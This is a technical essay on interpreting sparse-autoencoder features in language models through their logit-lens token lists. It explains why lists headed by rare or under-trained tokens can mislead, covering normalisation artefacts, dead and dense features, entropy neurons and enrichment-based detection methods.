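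It is usually hard to tell whether a real token list is contaminated, because nobody knows independently what the feature represents. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, worked with vectors whose intended meaning was known. He had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 short stories, each depicting one of 171 emotions, and ran them through Google's Gemma 2 27B. He built each emotion's vector by averaging the activations over its stories, subtracting the average over all emotions, and removing directions that also varied in emotionally neutral text.

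Multiplying the vector for "nervous" by the output matrix gave five forms of "anxiety" and "nervousness". The vector for "guilty" gave "guilt", followed by "carteles", "irée", an uncommon Korean syllable and "etl". For "surprised", the top token was "shock", but the top five also included a Tibetan letter and an emoji. Hollowell argues that a tidy list of English words would have been more surprising, because the vocabulary consists of symbols, emoji, and words and fragments from many languages.

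The size of the vocabulary supports this, because the highest chance score rises with the number of entries. If all the vectors had equal length, the highest of 50,000 chance scores would typically be about 4.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 256,000, the size of Gemma's vocabulary, would be about 4.5. The odd tokens in Hollowell's lists may therefore have reached the top by chance, without being under-trained.

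### Vectors with almost no length

Some lists are nearly the same for every vector that produces them. This happens when someone passes a very short vector through the model's full final normalisation before multiplying by the output matrix. In GPT-2 the normalisation is

norm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / √(var(x) + ε) + β

where γ is the learned scale, β is the learned shift or bias, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The small constant ε, 0.00001 in GPT-2, prevents division by zero. If x is the zero vector, the first term vanishes and only β remains. The list then ranks tokens by β · u_t, which depends on the model alone.

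In *Backward Lens*, Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) found many such lists while projecting gradients, the vectors that training uses to change a model's weights. In one example, they took the gradient that would make GPT-2 medium complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris" instead of "Barcelona". One weight matrix in layer 14 received 4,096 gradient vectors. "Paris" topped the lists of the longest vectors, whose lengths ranged from about 0.3 to 1.2. The shortest vectors had a length of 0.001, and their lists began with a comma, "the" and "and", as the zero vector's list does. At the bottom of these lists were "VIDIA" and "advertisement", followed by "Companies", "Dialogue" or "Magikarp".

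Normalisation usually cancels differences in length, but ε prevents this for very short vectors. In GPT-2 medium, which has 1,024 dimensions, a vector of length 0.001 has a variance of about 10⁻⁹, ten thousand times smaller than ε. Dividing by √(var(x) + ε) therefore gives entries of about 0.01 instead of the usual 1 or so, and β outweighs them. A vector of length 0.033 has entries of about 0.3 after this division. The medium-sized gradients that Katz and colleagues list are about this long, and their token lists differ from the zero vector's.

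Common tokens come first in these lists and odd ones last because of how training moves rare tokens' vectors. The bias β is present in every final state, so it is part of the average state m, and training pushes unseen tokens' vectors away from m. Yamagiwa and colleagues treat β · u_t as a contribution to each token's logit that doesn't depend on the prompt. In GPT-2 small, they found that the tokens with the longest vectors, many of them rare, tend to have the most negative values of β · u_t. The list for a near-zero vector therefore roughly ranks the vocabulary by how probable each token is overall. Someone who reads it as a feature's token list would wrongly conclude that the feature promotes function words and suppresses rare tokens such as "Magikarp".

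This artefact occurs only when a short vector passes through a normalisation step that includes ε and β. Multiplying a short vector directly by the output matrix gives small scores in the correct order. Decoder directions of length 1 are long enough to avoid the artefact, since in GPT-2 small ε would shrink their normalised entries by less than 1%. The artefact can affect decoder directions that are free to shrink during training, or a feature's contribution z_i d_i at a very weak activation. Even for longer vectors, including β adds a term unrelated to the feature to every token's score, so reversing the sign of v no longer exactly reverses the list.

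### Omitting the scale and the centring

A plain projection avoids the bias but leaves out the centring and the scale γ, which do affect what a feature contributes to the logits.

If the entries of v have mean v̄, the plain score of token t includes an extra term, v̄ times the sum of the entries in u_t. The model discards the mean of v, so this term has no effect in the model. If the rare tokens' output vectors have similar sums that differ from other tokens' sums, the term will shift the whole group up or down in the list. Gemma's normalisation does not subtract the mean, so this error cannot occur in Gemma.

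The scale can reorder tokens in any model whose γ varies between coordinates. Suppose v is 0.8 in a coordinate that the model multiplies by 0.1, and 0.6 in a coordinate that it multiplies by 1. A token whose output vector is a unit vector along the first coordinate has a plain score of 0.8, but v adds only 0.08 to its logit. A token whose output vector is a unit vector along the second has a lower plain score, 0.6, but v adds all 0.6 to its logit.

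In Gemma 2 27B some of these multipliers reach about 82, so whether to include them matters a great deal. Researchers can easily make this choice by accident. Hollowell points out that TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, by default folds the normalisation's weights into the output matrix when it loads a model. Multiplying v by the folded matrix includes the scale, while multiplying it by the original matrix leaves the scale out. Two researchers can therefore run the same line of code on the same vector and get different token lists without noticing why.

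Including the scale did not make Hollowell's lists cleaner. When he applied Gemma's final normalisation before projecting, "guilt" dropped out of the top five for "guilty", the list for "sad" filled with fragments, and those for "afraid" and "surprised" began with unrelated fragments. The list for "angry" stayed clean, and the one for "calm" arguably improved. Hollowell argues that a real activation has a baseline variance that limits the effect of the large multipliers. A difference between averages has no such baseline, so the multipliers amplify directions unrelated to the emotion. He concludes that the plain projection is the right way to see which tokens' output vectors align with a constructed vector.

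That conclusion is reasonable for alignment, but it does not carry over to the vector's effect on the logits. Suppose the model is in state x and something adds zv to it. If ρ is the divisor in the normalisation and stays fixed, the result is

γ ⊙ (x + zv) / ρ = γ ⊙ x / ρ + z(γ ⊙ v) / ρ

The multipliers act on v in the same way for every x. The baseline affects only ρ, a single number that scales all the contributions equally and so cannot change their order. The list computed with the scale therefore describes the vector's direct effect more accurately, even where it is harder to read. Hollowell took his vectors from layer 31 of 46, and fourteen more layers run after it, so the direct effect may be a small part of what these vectors do.

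### High scores and small changes in probability

Even a correct list ranks tokens by the change in their logits, and a large change in a logit can be a negligible change in probability. If a token has probability p and only its own logit changes, by δ, the new probability is

p′ = p e^δ / (1 − p + p e^δ)

Adding 2 to the logit of a rare token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ raises that probability to about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹. Adding 1 to the logit of an ordinary token with a probability of 0.01 raises that probability to about 0.027. The rare token would rank higher on the token list, but the ordinary token gains about 2.6 million times as much probability.

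A feature changes all the logits together. For a small activation z, the change in token t's probability is approximately

Δp_t ≈ z p_t (s_t − s̄)

where s_t is the token's score, including the scale and the divisor, and s̄ is the average score weighted by the current probabilities. A token list sorts by s_t and ignores p_t. The highest scores on a typical list differ by a factor of two at most, while the probabilities of the same tokens can differ by a factor of a million or more, so the order of the probability changes may have little to do with the order of the list.

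Some versions of the method report probabilities instead of scores, but this does not solve the problem. Katz and colleagues, for example, end their projection with a softmax, which leaves the tokens in the same order as the scores. The softmax also treats the vector as though it were the model's entire final state, so its output is not the change in the model's probabilities.

Even many rare tokens together gain little probability. If 500 tokens each have a probability of 10⁻⁹ and a feature adds 2 to all their logits, their combined probability rises from 0.00005% to about 0.0004%. Lowering their logits has an even smaller effect, because a token cannot lose more probability than it has. At the word "hope" on the Apollo Research dashboard, the five lowest contributions are all close to −9 and include "ThumbnailImage" and "ActionCode". The highest is +1.634, for "and". If the rare tokens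 already had almost no probability there, lowering their logits by about 9 would change almost nothing, and the smaller contribution to "and" would have a much larger effect.

A rare token's place on the list can be informative if the context makes the token probable. Partway through a multi-byte character, one of the possible continuation bytes may well have a probability of 0.01 or more, even if it is rare in the training text overall. A feature that fires there and adds 1 to that byte's logit has as much effect as it would on an ordinary word with the same probability. Distinguishing this case from one where the token's probability is only 10⁻⁹ requires the model's probabilities on the passages where the feature fires, which a token list doesn't contain.

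Rare tokens can also matter when an experimenter steers the model by amplifying a feature far beyond its normal strength. Suppose the feature above adds 2 to the logits of the 500 rare tokens and 1 to the logit of the ordinary token with probability 0.01. At eight times the strength, it adds 16 and 8. If the other logits don't change, the ordinary token's probability rises to about 85%, and the rare tokens together reach about 13%, even though the feature barely changes their probability at its normal strength.

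## What the autoencoder's training contributes

Any direction can produce a list of rare tokens, but training determines which directions an autoencoder contains. A feature that fires on one token usually has that token at the top of its list, and the list is then correct even if the token is rare. A feature that almost never fires tends to keep a random decoder direction, so its list is meaningless. Features that fire on a large share of tokens are harder to judge, because some may regulate the probability of rare tokens.

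### Features for single tokens

An autoencoder lowers its loss most by reconstructing the activations that occur most often. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, argue that in a language model these come from short, common pieces of text. In OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, some short sequences occur more than a million times as often as others. The last few tokens also largely determine an activation. When Dooms and Wilhelm cut GPT-2 small's input to the last three tokens, the activations kept roughly the same direction at every layer. The autoencoder is therefore trained repeatedly on nearly the same few activations.

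Suppose a feature devoted to token t reduces the squared error by e_t each time t occurs, and t makes up a fraction f_t of the text. The feature then lowers the average error by about f_t e_t. For equal e_t, a feature for a token that occurs once in a thousand tokens lowers the average error a thousand times as much as a feature for one that occurs once in a million. Each GPT-2 autoencoder has 24,576 features for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so even if every feature were devoted to a single token, at least half the vocabulary would have no feature of its own. Dooms and Wilhelm conclude that the most common tokens each get their own feature, while less common tokens share one, usually with tokens of similar meaning.

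They measured the same GPT-2 small autoencoders that the Neuronpedia lists come from. In layers 5, 8 and 11, more frequent tokens have lower reconstruction error. They also fed the model single tokens, each preceded only by a start marker, and recorded which features fired. In layer 8, 76% of the features fired on at least one token. For 39% of these, the test correctly predicted the token that activates the feature most strongly, and for 66% it predicted at least one of the top tokens. They estimate that 35–45% of features mainly reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs.

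They also labelled the first 21 features of layer 8 by hand. Nine represent one token each, including "in", "told", "example" and "With". Another feature combines "Anglo", "Alred" and "Pf", so tokens can share a feature without having any obvious meaning in common. One of the nine single-token features is labelled "Ļ", which looks like junk. In GPT-2's notation this character stands for the byte 0x99, which in English web text is usually the last byte of a curly apostrophe. A feature with "Ļ" at the top of its list may therefore represent one of the most common tokens on the web.

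If these features exist because the autoencoder has to reconstruct tokens, giving it another way to do so should make them disappear. Dooms and Wilhelm added a lookup table with one learned vector per token:

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec + W_lookup(t)

Here t is the current token. The encoder does not use the table. Each vector in the table starts as half the activation that the model produces for its token alone. With the table, fewer than 5% of features responded strongly to single tokens, and the autoencoder needed about 25% fewer active features for the same reconstruction quality. In a blind comparison, 20 features per autoencoder were scored from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep semantics). Adding the table raised the average from 1.7 to 3.0 for autoencoders that keep only the K largest activations. The averages are rough because the samples were small, but the drop in token features supports the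 imbalance argument.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a much stricter definition in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (This is separate from the 2024 study of token probabilities, whose first author is also named Cho.) They examined the 20 top activating tokens for each of 3.9 million features from six models. A single-token feature had to meet three conditions: the second-strongest activation was at least 30% below the strongest, one word and its variants filled at least 12 of the 20 places, and the token was a complete word. In GPT-2 small, 364 features qualified, 331 of them in layer 0. The reported figure of 1.48% is a share of the features in one layer, and the share across all twelve layers is 0.12%.

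In layer 8, Cho and colleagues found one qualifying feature, whereas Dooms and Wilhelm found nine among the first 21. Their different definitions probably explain most of this gap. In GPT-2 small, 4,227 features met the two numerical conditions, and the complete-word rule removed 3,863 of them. That rule excludes word fragments and stray bytes, which are common on odd-looking token lists, so the results provide little evidence about features for those tokens.

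Token lists work well for the features that did qualify. The decoder directions of these features had an average cosine of 0.674 with the input vector of the token they respond to. The average was 0.392 for all other features, which Cho and colleagues call polysemantic because they respond to several things. When the researchers multiplied the decoder directions by the output matrix, the highest-scoring token was also the one that most activates the feature for 89% of the qualifying features, compared with 12% of the others.

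The 89% is not independent evidence that these features promote their tokens. Almost all the qualifying features come from GPT-2 and Gemma models, whose tied embeddings tend to put the current token high on a feature's list even if the feature doesn't promote it. The list still correctly shows what the feature responds to.

Rare tokens seldom have a single-token feature. In GPT-2's layer 0, 66.5% of these features are for tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 by frequency, and 27.8% are for rarer ones. Since about 40,000 tokens rank below 10,000, a token in the middle range is roughly eleven times as likely to have its own feature. About 1.9% of the 1,000 most common tokens have one, compared with 2.4% in the middle range, so the shortfall is mainly among rare tokens. Cho and colleagues describe a "Goldilocks zone" that also leaves out the most common tokens, which account for only 5.7%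 of single-token features, but that share is low mainly because the group is small.

A token that never occurs in the autoencoder's training text has f_t = 0, so training does not reward the autoencoder for learning a feature for it. A list headed by a nearly unused token such as " TheNitromeFan" is therefore unlikely to belong to a feature for that token. Rare tokens that do occur are more likely to share a feature, as the continuation bytes in GPT-2's layer 7 seem to, in which case the list describes the group.

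### What happens when a single-token feature is removed

Cho and colleagues also tested whether single-token features affect the model's output. Wherever a feature was active, they replaced the residual stream x with x − z_i d_i and measured the change in the logit of the feature's token. They chose features by decoder direction alone, ranking all tokens by the cosine between the feature's decoder direction and each token's input vector. They kept a feature if its best cosine exceeded 0.2 and its lead over the second was among the largest 1% in that layer. In a tied model, this ranking is close to an ordinary token list with all token vectors scaled to equal length, so the experiment also tests lists on which one token is far ahead of the rest.

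In 178 of 208 layers, removing these features lowered the token's logit significantly more than removing other features with similar activation strength. The table gives the results by model and autoencoder family. GemmaScope is Google's set of autoencoders for its Gemma models, and LlamaScope is a similar set for Llama. Independent researchers trained the BatchTopK autoencoders. The last column gives the share of features whose token stayed within twice its previous rank when Cho and colleagues applied the output matrix at the same layer.

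| Model | Autoencoder family | Layers with a significant drop | Median change in the token's logit | Token roughly keeps its rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 68% |
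| Llama 3.1 8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 96% |

Most of these effects are tiny. A change of −0.005 lowers a token's odds by half a percent. The averages are larger because some features matter much more than others, and the averages grow with depth. For GemmaScope on Gemma 2 2B, the average drop was 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. But removing features in early layers disturbed the token readings of later layers more than removing late features did.

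The effect of removing a token's feature also depends on the autoencoder family. In layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, removing the feature for "al" (as in "et al.") lowered the token's logit by 0.38 with GemmaScope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK. Cho and colleagues compared 627 pairs of features for the same tokens and found stronger effects in BatchTopK. But when they compared autoencoders that differed mainly in activation function, the type that keeps the K largest activations had weaker effects. They conclude that the activation function alone cannot explain the difference and that other parts of the training recipe probably contribute. Two features with the same token at the top of their lists can therefore differ greatly in importance.

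Part of the drop in the logit follows from how the features were chosen, because subtracting a decoder direction that points towards a token's output vector directly lowers that token's logit. As a check, the researchers removed other features whose decoder directions were as close as possible to the same token's input vector. In layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered the logit by 1.32 on average, compared with 1.91 for the single-token features. The single-token features had the larger effect in eight of the nine cases tested.

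When a feature fires on its own token, such as " told", the test measures the logit for " told" as the *next* word, although English rarely repeats a word immediately. A drop in that logit confirms the direct effect that the token list describes, but " told" may already have had almost no probability there.

This evidence does not cover truly rare tokens, because Cho and colleagues excluded features active at fewer than five positions in their 524,288 tokens of text. That cutoff rules out a feature for any token rarer than about ten in a million.

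### Features that almost never fire

Features for rare tokens and features that have failed to learn anything both fire rarely. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that most features of very wide autoencoders fell into an "ultralow density cluster", where density is the share of tokens on which a feature fires. These features had no obvious interpretation and took up most of the autoencoders' capacity.

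Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that when the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replicated the work, he found that the encoder directions of these features were almost identical. An autoencoder trained from a different random seed had the same common direction. The features' decoder directions, however, had nothing in common and were indistinguishable from random vectors. Nanda looked for a meaning of the common encoder direction in example texts and the vocabulary, among other places, but found none.

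Anthropic's explanation is that these features are dying. The gradient of the training loss shows how this works. Let w_i be the encoder direction of feature i, and let e = x − x̂ be the reconstruction error. Bricken and colleagues' autoencoder subtracts the decoder bias b_dec from its input, so when the feature is active

∂L/∂w_i = (λ − 2 d_i · e)(x − b_dec)

∂L/∂d_i = −2 z_i e

When the feature is inactive, both gradients are zero. The first bracket compares the sparsity penalty λ with the feature's usefulness. It is positive, and gradient descent reduces the feature's activation, unless the decoder direction d_i aligns with the error closely enough that d_i · e exceeds λ/2. A random direction in a high-dimensional space rarely aligns closely with any given vector, so a feature that doesn't find a useful decoder direction early on is pushed to fire less. This push occurs only when the feature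 fires, so it becomes less frequent over time, which would explain why so many features end up firing very rarely instead of stopping completely.

The gradient also explains why the encoder directions agree. Each of these updates subtracts a multiple of x − b_dec from w_i. Parts of the input that vary between texts tend to average out, but any constant part accumulates. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoder on the activations of neurons inside the language model, some of which were only weakly active across the dataset. For those neurons, subtracting b_dec leaves a nearly constant non-zero input. Anthropic found that dying features put almost all their encoder weight on these neurons, which in effect gives the features a more negative bias. Other features had similar weights on these neurons, but also had large weights on others. The output vectors of under-trained tokens come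 to share a direction in much the same way.

But a token list is computed from the decoder direction, and the decoder directions don't converge. The second gradient contains the activation z_i, so a feature that fires rarely and weakly keeps a decoder direction close to its random starting point. Its token list is therefore that of a random direction. In the invented vocabulary used earlier, about one random direction in seven had mostly rare tokens in its top ten. Some dying features will therefore look like rare-token features by accident, but most will have lists of unrelated ordinary tokens. This makes a rare-token list weak evidence that a feature is dead, and a feature whose list contains ordinary words may still be dead.

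Dooms and Wilhelm saw a different form of the same failure in one of their autoencoders, which keeps only the K largest activations and has no sparsity penalty. They had initialized each encoder direction as a copy of its decoder direction. In one group of features, the two directions still had a cosine of about 0.9 at the end of training. These were almost exactly the features whose activations never exceeded 3, while a working feature can reach well above 10. In this design, a feature that is never among the K largest gets no gradient, so these features probably stayed where they started. Nearly all of them had a cosine below 0.2 with every feature in the public GPT-2 autoencoders, and most were hard to interpret.

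Later training methods have reduced the problem but have not eliminated it everywhere. Bricken and colleagues reset silent features during training. Ghost gradients, a later technique, add a loss term that trains silent features to reproduce the current reconstruction error. Anthropic reported in February 2024 that ghost gradients helped a lot in one-layer models but made little difference in initial experiments on larger ones. A bug had applied them to every feature at the start of training, and fixing it made the training loss worse. Anthropic's researchers said they did not fully understand why the technique worked.

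Joseph Bloom, who trained the public GPT-2 small autoencoders, listed ghost gradients among his most useful methods in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024). Features with purely random decoder directions may therefore be less common on GPT-2's Neuronpedia pages than in the 2023 autoencoders. If a feature stays inactive despite ghost gradients, its decoder direction reflects past reconstruction errors, so its token list isn't quite random, but it doesn't describe anything the feature does. More recent autoencoders that keep only the K largest activations, with some further changes to training, have few dead features even with millions of features. Dead features are therefore a greater concern for lists from some autoencoders than from others.

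### Features that fire on many tokens

Dense features, at the other extreme, fire on more than about 10% of tokens. They also had a reputation as training failures. In 2024, Anthropic tried a sparsity penalty that levels off for strong feature activations. The resulting autoencoders reconstructed the model's activations better, but they had many more dense features and were much harder to interpret.

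Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether training creates dense features or finds something in the model. They started with an autoencoder for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B (layer 25). They removed the directions spanned by its dense features from the model's activations, then trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder had almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of other features, the new autoencoder did learn dense features. Dense features therefore reflect something in the activations, though this doesn't tell us what each one represents.

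Most dense features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. An activation can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Reversing a direction reverses the sign of every token's score, so the top of one feature's token list is the bottom of the other's. If one feature in a pair appears to promote rare tokens, the other will appear to suppress them, so it makes sense to interpret the two together.

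Some dense features have token lists that look odd but correctly describe a class of tokens. Sun and colleagues found 114 features in layer 25 for which at least 90% of the 100 highest-scoring or lowest-scoring tokens begin with the same character. Of these, 21 were dense, a fifth of all the dense features in that layer. For one, 98% of the top 100 tokens begin with R, but someone who saw only "RI", "rb", "getR" and "RS" might conclude that the feature represents code or abbreviations.

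Another group of features has token lists that don't describe what the features do. The output matrix stretches some directions of the residual stream and almost erases others. A singular value decomposition sorts the directions by this effect, and the last few form an approximate null space, where even a large component barely changes any logit. Sun and colleagues measured how much of each feature's encoder direction lies in the last ten directions. The share was above 0.2 for only 0.4% of the features in layer 25, but three quarters of these were dense, making up 40% of the layer's dense features. These features typically promote under-trained tokens.

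Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, had already found neurons that use this null space. In GPT-2 small, the output matrix scales roughly a dozen of 768 directions almost to zero. Certain neurons in the final layer have unusually large output weights but write almost entirely into these directions. They still affect the prediction, because the large component they add to the residual stream increases the divisor in the final normalisation, which shrinks all the logits together.

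Suppose, with invented numbers, that the residual stream has length 100 and a neuron adds a component of length 75 at right angles to it. The new length is 125, so every logit contribution from the original vector shrinks by a fifth. If the best token was 4 logits ahead of the second, its odds against that token fall from about 55 to 1 to about 25 to 1. The order of the tokens stays the same, but the distribution is flatter and so has higher entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Stolfo and colleagues call neurons that have this effect entropy neurons.

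They tested this mechanism by setting each neuron to its average activation and measuring the change in loss, once normally and once with the divisor fixed at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, fixing the divisor made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons, fixing it removed much of the change in loss, and in some cases most. One of these six seems to act as a hedge. It slightly increases the loss when the model's prediction is right and prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

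Sun and colleagues ran a similar test on their null-space features. Removing one pair of opposite features lowered the entropy of Gemma's predictions, and the change was much smaller when they froze the divisor. The pair's activation also correlated strongly with entropy. These features have a function, but it can't be inferred from a list of under-trained tokens. Some other null-space features had almost no effect on entropy, and the researchers suspect that those track different internal signals.

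It is less clear why under-trained tokens top these lists. If a decoder direction lies mostly in the null space, all its scores are small, and dividing the direction by its length hides how weak the whole list is. A token can then reach the top with only a slightly larger component in the null space than other tokens have. Under-trained tokens may have this larger component because training hardly corrects the output vector of a token with almost no probability. If a common token responded to an entropy signal, the model's predictions would get worse and training would correct the token's vector. This explanation is a guess, and Sun and colleagues do not test it.

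### When rare tokens are part of the function

For another kind of neuron, a list of rare tokens would describe the function fairly well. Stolfo and colleagues noticed that when Pythia 410M is uncertain, its predictions come closer to the overall token frequencies in its training data. They looked for neurons that control this. For each token they computed

v_t = log f_t − (average of log f over the vocabulary)

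which gives one number per token and so defines a direction in the space of logits. Adding a multiple of v to the logits raises common tokens and lowers rare ones. In the final layer they found neurons whose effect runs largely through this direction, and they call them token frequency neurons. They also found some in GPT-2 small and Pythia 1B.

One such neuron in Pythia 410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. When it is more active, the model's predictions move closer to the overall token frequencies, because on average the model predicts common tokens more often than they occur. A list of rare tokens would correctly show the direction of the neuron's effect, but most of the change in probability is on common tokens. "Suppresses common tokens" would therefore be a better label than a list of the ten rarest tokens.

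These are neurons, and none of the six classes of dense feature that Sun and colleagues describe is for token frequency. But those classes account for less than half of the dense features they found. An autoencoder trained on the last layers of a model has to reconstruct what the frequency neurons write there, so it may well contain features with the same function.

A list of rare tokens could therefore belong to a feature that regulates token frequency, to one that regulates entropy, or to one whose list the shared rare-token direction has contaminated. The top ten tokens may look the same in all three cases. The full set of scores and the two kinds of removal experiment should give different results:

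| Evidence | Regulates token frequency | Regulates entropy through the divisor | Contaminated list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of ordinary tokens | follow frequency across the vocabulary | are all small | follow the feature's own theme, with little relation to frequency |
| Effect of removal with the divisor held fixed | mostly unchanged | mostly gone | mostly unchanged |
| Effect of removal with the frequency part restored | mostly gone | partly reduced | mostly unchanged |

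The last row uses a correction that Stolfo and colleagues apply to the logits. If l is the vector of logits before the removal and l′ the vector after it, they compute

l̃ = l′ + [(l − l′) · v / ‖v‖²] v

This undoes the part of the change that lies along v and leaves the rest in place. If the loss then returns to near its original value, the feature was acting through token frequency.

The first row of the table is weak evidence at best. Output vectors encode token frequency along a few directions, so many decoder directions will have scores that rise or fall somewhat with frequency by chance. The removal experiments are stronger evidence, but a feature that only changes the logits of under-trained tokens could fail all of them, because changing the logits of tokens with almost no probability hardly affects the loss. Its token list would accurately describe its effect on the logits but would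 be of little use for predicting what the model writes.

GPT-2's " RandomRedditor" feature is a useful case for the first row. Its highest-scoring tokens are barely used, so if it followed frequency across the whole vocabulary, its lowest-scoring tokens should be the most common ones, such as "the" and the comma. They are mostly words of moderate frequency, such as "collector", which is evidence against a general frequency function.

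## How to detect junk and rare-token features

A feature's projection gives a score to each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, so the ten highest-scoring tokens are a tiny part of it. The full set of scores shows how many tokens the feature affects and how strongly, but not whether those tokens mean anything. Detecting a rare-token feature also requires a list of under-trained tokens, a comparison with random directions and experiments on the running model. No published detector or count of rare-token features seems to exist. The procedure below combines published methods, and nobody has validated the combination.

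### The shape of the score distribution

In *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, Bloom and Lin summarised the scores of each layer 8 feature with three statistics. If s_t is the score of token t, μ is the average score and V is the size of the vocabulary, then

σ² = (1/V) Σ_t (s_t − μ)²

skewness = (1/V) Σ_t ((s_t − μ)/σ)³

kurtosis = (1/V) Σ_t ((s_t − μ)/σ)⁴

The standard deviation σ measures how widely the scores spread. Skewness is positive when the longer tail is on the high side and negative when it is on the low side. Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are, and a bell curve has a kurtosis of 3.

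The approach follows *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024), which used it to sort neurons. The paper's prediction neurons raise the logits of a coherent set of tokens and have little effect on most others, which gives high kurtosis and positive skewness. One of them promotes the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. Suppression neurons lower the logits of such a set, so their skewness is negative. Partition neurons raise the logits of one large group of tokens and lower the rest, which gives a high variance. The pattern was much the same in five Pythia models, so it does not depend on GPT-2's tied embeddings.

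Bloom and Lin suggest four similar classes for features:

| Class | Statistics | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| Local context | high kurtosis, low standard deviation | promotes one token or a small set, such as closing brackets or quotation marks |
| Partition | high standard deviation, positive skewness, low kurtosis | separates tokens by leading space or capital letter |
| Prediction | high skewness, standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.07 | promotes a set such as digits, words in capitals or one verb form |
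| Suppression | negative skewness, low kurtosis | lowers a set of tokens |

These classes are regions of a scatter plot without exact boundaries. Bloom and Lin did not count the features in each, and they suspect that suppression features may be partition features that act in narrower contexts. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025), a later study of neurons, had to choose its own cut-offs. It fixes the number of partition neurons at 1,000, which implies a minimum variance of 0.0007, and sets the kurtosis threshold at about 234, high enough to keep the classes from overlapping. It finds prediction and suppression neurons by kurtosis alone, because absolute skewness rose and fell with kurtosis, and then uses the sign of the skewness to help tell the two apart.

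High kurtosis cannot distinguish a meaningful set of tokens from an under-trained one, because the formula ignores which token has which score. In the earlier invented vocabulary of 500 rare and 49,500 ordinary tokens, scores have a standard deviation of 0.108 within each group. A direction that raises the rare group by 0.6 gives the full set of scores a skewness of 1.1 and a kurtosis of 8.2. A feature that raises 500 number tokens by 0.6 gives the same values. A feature that promotes a single token may have lower kurtosis than either, since one token 15 standard deviations above the mean raises the kurtosis of 50,000 scores only from 3 to about 4.

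Kurtosis also depends on the lengths of the tokens' output vectors when it is computed from inner products, as Bloom and Lin did. In GPT-2, the long vectors of some rare tokens can therefore make the tails heavier. Gurnee and colleagues used cosines, which remove differences in length between tokens.

The standard deviation is more informative when it is very low. Gurnee and colleagues found a final-layer neuron with the fifteenth-largest weights in its model but the lowest variance in its effects on the logits. It was an entropy neuron, which acts through the divisor of the final normalisation. A decoder direction of length 1 with an unusually small spread of scores may work the same way, so there is little reason to trust its token list, whatever tokens are on it.

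### Token set enrichment analysis

Bloom and Lin's other method does consider which tokens have the high scores. It tests whether a chosen set of tokens clusters at one end of a feature's ranking. They adapted it from a genetics paper, *Gene set enrichment analysis* (Subramanian, Tamayo and colleagues, 2005), which tested whether the genes of one biological pathway cluster in a ranking of all genes.

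1. Build a library of token sets. Bloom and Lin used simple patterns, such as tokens that start with a space (33,135 tokens) or consist of digits (1,691), four sets of verb forms from an automatic tagger, and the 300 most common boys' and girls' names.
2. For each feature, sort the vocabulary by score.
3. Walk down the ranking with a running sum. Add to it at each token in the set and subtract from it at each token outside.
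4. Take the sum's largest deviation from zero as the enrichment score.
5. Plot the scores of all features for each set and pick out the highest.
6. For those features, plot the set's tokens separately from the rest of the vocabulary and inspect the exceptions.

Suppose a vocabulary has ten tokens and the set's three members rank first, second and fifth. With equal steps, each member adds 1/3 to the running sum and each other token subtracts 1/7. The sum reaches 0.67 after two tokens, falls to 0.38 after four, peaks at 0.71 after the fifth and then declines to zero, so the enrichment score is 0.71. Subramanian and colleagues make each upward step proportional to the gene's own score, because equal steps had given high scores to sets whose members bunched together in the middle of the ranking.

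Their lung cancer data show why the whole ranking can be more informative than its top. Studies in Boston and Michigan each listed the 100 genes most associated with a poor outcome, and the two lists shared only 12. But the Boston genes as a group were clearly high in the full Michigan ranking.

Enrichment scores for features are useful but easy to misread. Among Bloom and Lin's verb sets, a feature for words ending in "-ing" had the highest score. The main tokens in the set that it did not promote were " Viking", "Ring" and "String", which the tagger had wrongly labelled as verbs. Another feature scored high for both past participles and past-tense verbs, since the two sets are hard to tell apart without context. A third seemed to promote boys' names, but tokens outside that set, including "Mr", also scored high, and the feature often fires on punctuation after "he" or "his".

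Bloom and Lin acknowledge that the method finds only sets that someone has thought to include and measures only the direct effect. They calculated no p-values and did not correct for the number of tests. They also plotted only the 5,000 features with the highest skewness, which leaves out features that mainly lower a set of tokens.

None of their sets consists of under-trained tokens. Adding such a set would make the method a rough detector, but the usual significance calculations would then fail badly.

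### Why a count of rare tokens misleads

Suppose the reference set of under-trained tokens makes up 1% of the vocabulary, and three of them appear among a feature's 20 highest-scoring tokens. If each place were an independent draw, the probability of three or more would be

1 − 0.99²⁰ − 20(0.01)(0.99)¹⁹ − 190(0.01)²(0.99)¹⁸ ≈ 0.001

This is weaker evidence about a single feature than it seems, because the draws are not independent. Under-trained tokens share a direction, so when one scores high, the others tend to as well.

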